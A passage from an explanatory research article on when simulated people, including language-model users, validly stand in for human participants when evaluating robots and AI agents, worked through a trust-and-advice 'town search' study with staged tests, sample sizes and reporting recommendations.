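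None of these studies of language models involved a robot. The evidence that simulated people are too cooperative comes from text conversations with customer-service agents. The simulated kitchen is closer to the town search, because the person acts and the assistant only advises, but the assistant has no body. Researchers have already used language models in place of people in robot simulators, as in *HODAgent*. The failures of the care robots suggest that realistic conversation would not be enough for a robot that has to touch someone.

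### Does too much cooperation mean a shared objective?

In customer service, the customer and the agent don't want exactly the same thing, since a customer may want a refund that the company's policy forbids. Real customers sometimes demanded that the agent waive a fee, while simulated ones tended to politely suggest an alternative. A simulator that gives way like this behaves as if the customer cared about the company's policy as well as the refund, which comes close to assuming that the customer and the agent share an objective.

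The simulator may also have the right goal but leave out the burden of pursuing it. Typing a long message takes effort, and answering the same question twice is annoying. If the instructions mention only the refund, the simulated customer has no reason to avoid either. This is like giving the soldier in the town search a time weight of zero. It is still an objective mismatch, but between the simulated person and the real one.

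Some of the difference between real and simulated customers has nothing to do with objectives. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with participants playing customers and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was mainly responsible for 62 per cent of the failures with real people and 40 per cent of those with simulated people. Real people can misunderstand the task or carry out only part of it, even if they want the agent to succeed. Because the participants were playing a role and had no refund of their own at stake, these studies can't show how strongly real customers would push for what they want.

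Simulated people who cooperate too much can make a system look better or worse than it is. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail makes a customer-service agent seem more capable than it is. In the town search, the simulated soldier followed bad advice more readily than the students seem to have, which made the misaligned robot look more harmful than it was.

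## When is a simulated person a valid first test?

Robot researchers often run "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden operator controls the robot while a participant believes it acts by itself. *The Oz of Wizard* (Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, 2009) argues that the field should also accept the reverse, called "Oz of Wizard", in which a real robot is paired with a simulated person.

"The Oz of Wizard" treats the whole system's behaviour as a function of the robot, the human and the environment, and sorts studies by which of these are real. It ranks studies with real robots and real people in the intended setting highest. It ranks "Wizard nor Oz" studies, where everything is simulated, lowest and argues that they have more to prove. The 2024 town-search simulation comes close to this category, since only the robot's planning program was real.

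Steinfeld and colleagues accept a simplified model of people when precise human models are hard to obtain and either the risk to participants is high or using participants is logistically infeasible. Their example is a specialist who wants to know how reliably a robot hand grips. Thousands of handshakes with all kinds of people would cost too much, the hand might break bones, and there may be no adequate database of human hand movements.

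They also accept simple models in early iterations, before experiments or more precise modelling, but recommend publishing such results only to justify those next steps for the robot.

The town search does not meet the main conditions, because a video game is safe and Bhat and colleagues easily found students to play it. The exception for early iterations fits better, and they published the simulation together with a human experiment. In their simulation, a misaligned robot could keep people's trust when threats were rare. By the same rule, this result is only a reason to run another experiment.

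### Is a simulated person as safe an assumption as a future robot?

Whenever a hidden operator plays a robot that nobody can build yet, researchers are assuming that someone can predict future technology. Steinfeld and colleagues argue that it is no riskier to assume that people follow a simple model.

Comparing simulated people with Wizard of Oz experiments is fair up to a point. Both methods give conditional results. Researchers learn from Wizard of Oz experiments how people would react if robots could do something, and from simulated people how a robot would perform if people behaved in some way. Researchers also leave much unchecked in Wizard of Oz experiments, even though the method is accepted. Riek reviewed 54 of them from 2001 to 2011, and only two (3.7 per cent) reported measuring the operator's errors.

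In a Wizard of Oz experiment, an operator imitates a robot that engineers can then work towards, but nobody can redesign people to fit a simulation's model of them. A Wizard of Oz experiment on trust also records the trust of real people, while a simulation records the output of the researchers' own formula.

Steinfeld and colleagues mainly have in mind enabling technologies such as computer vision and learning algorithms. So their defence applies much better to the robot's method of inferring the soldier's weights than to the results about trust.

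### Which human traits should vary?

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists seven traits that affect the advice people give to a learning machine. The same traits matter in the town search because the robot, although it advises the person, also learns from the person's choices and ratings.

| Trait | Meaning | A version for the simulated soldier |
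|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How appropriate the information is | Chooses more or less randomly |
| Availability | Whether the person responds at all | Skips some trust ratings |
| Concept drift | Intentions shift over time | Cares more about time as it runs out |
| Reward bias | Prefers giving praise or criticism | Rates successes generously or failures harshly |
| Cognitive bias | Has preconceptions about the machine | Is sure from the start that the drone exaggerates |
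| Knowledge level | Knows much or little about the problem | Knows roughly how many threats the town has |
| Latency | Responds late | Rates the previous building's advice |

The 2024 simulation varied something like reward bias by drawing different trust parameters, but it kept the other traits fixed.

Bignold and colleagues demonstrated their method on a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A simulated adviser approved or disapproved of the car's actions. They varied the adviser's accuracy and availability from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20, and ran 100 experiments with each of the 36 resulting advisers. A small amount of mostly accurate advice sped up learning a lot. Performance suffered most when accuracy fell to 40 per cent.

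The drop follows from how the feedback was scored. The car gained a point for approval and lost one for disapproval, so if the adviser's accuracy was $p$, the right action earned $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. That is 0.2 at 60 per cent and −0.2 at 40 per cent, where the adviser is in effect training the car to do the wrong thing. The experiment shows how accurate an adviser the algorithm needs, but only a study of people could show how accurate they are. Bignold and colleagues therefore call results from simulated users "indicative".

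They also adopt three principles from research on spoken dialogue systems. A simulated user should do nothing that the intended users would not do, should be able to do everything they might do, and should vary as they do, including the occasional outlier. The soldier does not meet the second principle, since real participants can stop reading the advice or give up on the mission.

### Four claims and what each requires

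How realistic a simulated person has to be depends on what the researchers want to claim. The least demanding claim is that an algorithm runs and recovers an objective the researchers already know. The right test of this claim is a same-model test, in which the simulated person follows exactly the model that the algorithm assumes. The person's choices must also contain enough information to identify the objective. The model does not have to describe real people accurately, so success is not evidence about them.

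Researchers may also claim that a strategy fails even under favourable assumptions. If a robot cannot learn the weights of soldiers who behave as its own model predicts, it will probably not learn the weights of students who don't behave that way. This argument works only if every simplification helps the strategy, and researchers can easily misjudge which ones do. For example, the soldier's compliance helps only a robot that gives good advice.

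When both partners were very cautious, sharing the soldier's weights helped the robot but the success rule hurt it, and trust was low. The simulation therefore does not show that full alignment fails with cautious people.

Researchers need a less realistic simulation to rank two strategies than to predict how well either will do, but it still needs some realism. Balog and Zhai make this point about search engines and similar systems, and see simulation as a way to narrow down the alternatives before testing the best ones on real users. The simulation's errors must be similar for both strategies, or small compared with the gap between them. If each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the predicted gap is more than $2\varepsilon$, the predicted order is correct.

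In the uniform-prior experiment, the hand calculation missed participants' average final trust by 0.02 for the non-learner and 0.17 for the adaptive learner. Errors of up to 0.17 for each robot could not have reversed a predicted gap of more than 0.34, and the predicted gap was 0.46. In the fitted-prior experiment, final trust in the three robots differed by at most 0.05, so a simulation with errors of 0.17 could not have ranked them. Researchers learn the size of these errors only by testing people.

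An error in a simulated person is especially dangerous when it favours one system. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told simulated users to excuse one AI agent's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. This bias changed the agents' ranks, but three existing sets of measures for judging simulated users failed to detect it.

The hardest claim to support with simulated people is that an effect has a given size in real people. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) gives an example in which two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator predicts 0.05 and 0.8, and another predicts 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, but only the second gives a reasonable idea of the difference between them.

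To support a claim about the size of an effect, simulated people must match the population in what they value, how they trust and how they choose, and any remaining errors must not depend on the strategy. High average accuracy is not enough. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers replaced human data with predictions that were 90 per cent accurate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time, because the errors were related to the variables under study.

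Subtracting a constant does not necessarily correct the errors in results from simulated people. In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Hullman and colleagues recommend calibrating the simulation with human data instead. One method starts with the average for real participants and adjusts it:

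$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{new}} - \bar f_{\text{same}}\big)$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{same}}$ is the average prediction for the people in the experiment, $\bar f_{\text{new}}$ is the average prediction for a much larger simulated group from the same population, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the simulation gets. If the experiment happened to recruit unusually trusting people, and the predictions reflect that, the adjustment corrects for it. If the predictions are useless, $\lambda$ should be close to zero, which leaves the human average almost unchanged.

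The gains have been modest so far. In one study, adding 100,000 predictions by a language model to 10,000 human decisions was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. This implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between predictions and decisions. With a correlation of 0.8 and unlimited simulated soldiers, 24 students could in theory be worth 67, but $\lambda$ can't be estimated reliably from so few people.

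### A staged test for the town search

No single score can show that a simulated person is a valid substitute for a real one. Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes measuring a simulator's reliability as a largely open problem, and calls the requirements in one existing framework necessary but far from sufficient. Researchers can still order their tests so that each result could lead them to stop or change the study before they recruit many people. The stages below do this for the town search. Their sample sizes assume that final trust has a standard deviation of 0.3 for each robot, roughly as it did among the students, and that a person's trust in one robot is unrelated to their trust in another.

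A simulated soldier can test whether the robot's program recovers a known health weight. The soldier follows the robot's own behaviour model, and the researchers draw the soldier's health weight from the robot's prior. They also give the robot the soldier's true trust at first. Under these conditions, the robot's 90 per cent intervals should contain the true weight in about 900 of 1,000 missions. If only 800 do, the program has a fault, and the study should stop until someone finds it.

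The researchers can then let the robot estimate trust for itself, and count how often its advice differs from the best advice for the soldier's true weight. This count matters more than the error in the estimated weight, because that error often doesn't change the advice.

Very trusting soldiers are likely to cause trouble because they rarely override the robot's advice. Suppose a soldier with a health weight of 0.7 keeps a trust of 0.9 and the robot advises going in. At a reading of 0.9, the soldier overrides this advice only 9.6 per cent of the time. In a town with 12 such buildings, the robot would see no overrides in about three missions in ten. The remedy is to have the soldier sometimes choose before seeing the advice. A soldier deciding alone would send for the vehicle 96 per cent of the time, whatever their trust, so the robot could learn a lot from a single choice.

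The researchers should vary the soldier's weights and the robot's weights independently. Ten health weights for each, five threat levels and three strategies give 1,500 conditions. With 200 missions per condition, the standard error of final trust would be about 0.02. The researchers should include fixed robots that are too cautious and others that take too many risks, and score each mission by the soldier's weights as well as by trust. They should also repeat some conditions with different penalties.

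At this stage, researchers should also count how often two strategies give different advice. Suppose the non-learner always advises going in, and the non-adaptive learner differs from it at only two of 40 buildings. With the trust parameters from the earlier hand calculation and 23 threats, two extra successes would raise a health-first soldier's final trust from 0.35 to 0.38. An experiment would need more than 1,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. In that case, the researchers should drop one of the strategies or design a town where planning ahead makes more difference.

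Researchers can change how the simulated soldier behaves without changing what the robot assumes. The soldier might ignore the robot, do the opposite of what it says, choose more randomly, disbelieve the drone or change priorities halfway through. If the adaptive robot still ranks above the fixed one, researchers can continue the study with more confidence.

Some reversals are predictable. For a soldier with a health weight of 0.3, a fixed robot that always advises going in succeeds at every building, so the adaptive robot can't beat it. Suppose this soldier does the opposite of what the robot recommends when they distrust it. The adaptive robot will take a contrary choice as a sign that the soldier cares about health, start recommending the vehicle and lose trust. It will do worse than the fixed robot whenever it makes this mistake.

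The study can continue after a reversal, but the researchers should first run a small pilot to see whether people behave in the way that caused the reversal. For contrary behaviour, the earlier check on how often people reject each kind of advice would be enough. If many people do the opposite of what they are told, the robot needs a different behaviour model before the researchers compare strategies.

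The simulation should cover a wider range of trust parameters, including those of soldiers unlike any of the 45 people whose data were used to fit the original parameters. Under the trust rule, more successes out of 40 mean higher final trust whatever the parameters, so changing them can alter the ranking only by affecting what the robot learns. For instance, the adaptive robot's advantage could disappear if a soldier starts with almost complete trust and hardly ever overrides the advice.

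The size of the advantage varies much more. With 23 threats and a health-first soldier, the hand calculation gives these differences in final trust between an adaptive robot and one that always advises going in:

| Simulated soldier | Adaptive robot's advantage |
|---|---|
| Original parameters (100, 50, 10, 20) | 0.46 |
| A failure counts a quarter as much | 0.26 |
| A failure counts four times as much | 0.49 |
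| Disbeliever (5, 95, 1, 2) | 0.18 |
| Old experience fades by a fifth at each building | Roughly 0.7 |

The calculation assumes three failures before the adaptive robot learns the soldier's preference, or one for the disbeliever, who overrides the robot almost at once. An experiment would need about nine people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if the true average advantage were 0.46, and about 46 people if it were 0.18. Researchers who can recruit only 20 should choose a task in which the robots' advice differs more, or accept that they may miss a small effect.

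**A simulated person can be tested on human data that played no part in the fitting.** The two later experiments recorded 6,480 decisions with trust ratings. The researchers could fit a simulated soldier to each participant's mission with the non-learner, then give it the advice and threats from that participant's mission with the adaptive learner and predict the person's trust and choices. This would test whether the simulated soldier stays accurate when the robot changes.

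A replay cannot test a new robot because the recording does not show how the participant would respond to different behavior. Zhou and colleagues make this point about recorded sessions with AI agents. If the new robot recommends the vehicle where the old one recommended going in, the participant's response is unknown.

The fitted soldier's predictions should be compared with simple baselines. For people's choices, one baseline is a simulated soldier who ignores the advice and relies only on their own judgement. If this soldier predicts the choices as well as the fitted one, trust is not driving those choices, and the robot should stop planning around it. The students' performance scores already suggest that this may be partly true. For trust ratings, the baseline is the person's average from the earlier mission. If the fitted soldier doesn't predict ratings better than that average, the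 researchers should revise the trust rule before using it to rank anything.

Choices and trust need separate scores, because a simulated person can imitate behaviour well and still mispredict the outcome. In one of Bernard and Balog's comparisons, the simulator that behaved more like the reference users misestimated the agent's success rate by 80 percentage points, while a less similar one was off by 20. The researchers had generated the success labels with their own formula, so the comparison shows that a simulator can do better on one measure and worse on the other, but not how often this happens with real users.

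Deliberately adding a fault to the simulated people is also a useful test of the scores. When Zhou and colleagues made their simulated users stop too early, some measures of similarity to real users improved, because the original simulated users had taken more turns than real people and stopping early offset that error. In the town search, the researchers could replace the fitted soldiers with contrary ones. If the scores barely change, they are too insensitive to justify going on.

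**Researchers should test people both where the simulation predicts an effect and where it predicts none.** A simulation that finds effects everywhere will look good if researchers check only its positive predictions. Hullman and colleagues cite a large replication in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

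In the town search, people who put health first are predicted to trust the adaptive robot more than the fixed one. In the safer town suggested earlier, with eight threats instead of 23, trust in the fixed robot ends at 0.67 and the adaptive robot's advantage falls from 0.46 to 0.14. If the claim about low threat levels is right, the advantage should also shrink with real people.

The simulation predicts no clear difference for people who put time first. To get enough of them, the researchers could pay a larger bonus for speed, then use choices people make without advice to check that the bonus changed their priorities. Ruling out an important difference takes more people than detecting a large one. If the researchers decide in advance that a difference below 0.15 is negligible, they need about 70 people for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out anything larger.

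If both predictions hold, researchers have good grounds for using the soldier to rank similar robots in this task. If the adaptive robot also wins among people who put time first, something other than matching weights must be raising trust. People may like a robot that responds to them. If it wins in neither group, the researchers should return to the replay to find out whether the error is in the trust rule or in the choices. They should not adjust the soldier until it fits and then count the same participants as confirmation.

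The fitted-prior experiment partly tested a predicted null result, and trust was indeed about equal. But the simulation did not measure people's willingness to rely on a robot, so it could not predict that the adaptive learner would do worse in that respect.

### What should researchers report?

A study that uses a simulated person should report the behaviour model, all its parameters and where they came from, and whether the robot knew that model. It should state how many real people the parameters were based on, as well as the number of missions. It should also say which conditions reversed the ranking, which conditions the researchers tried but left out, and which of the four claims the results are meant to support.

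Researchers should publish their predictions before the human experiment starts, along with the smallest difference that would matter and the results that would count against the simulation. They should then report the simulated and human results side by side, including the failures. Hullman and colleagues suggest that if laboratories did this routinely, researchers could measure how far simulated rankings can be trusted in each field. For the town search, the first entry in such a record would list a threat level of 0.575, a gain in trust of 0.46 predicted by the hand calculation, and an observed gain of 0.31.
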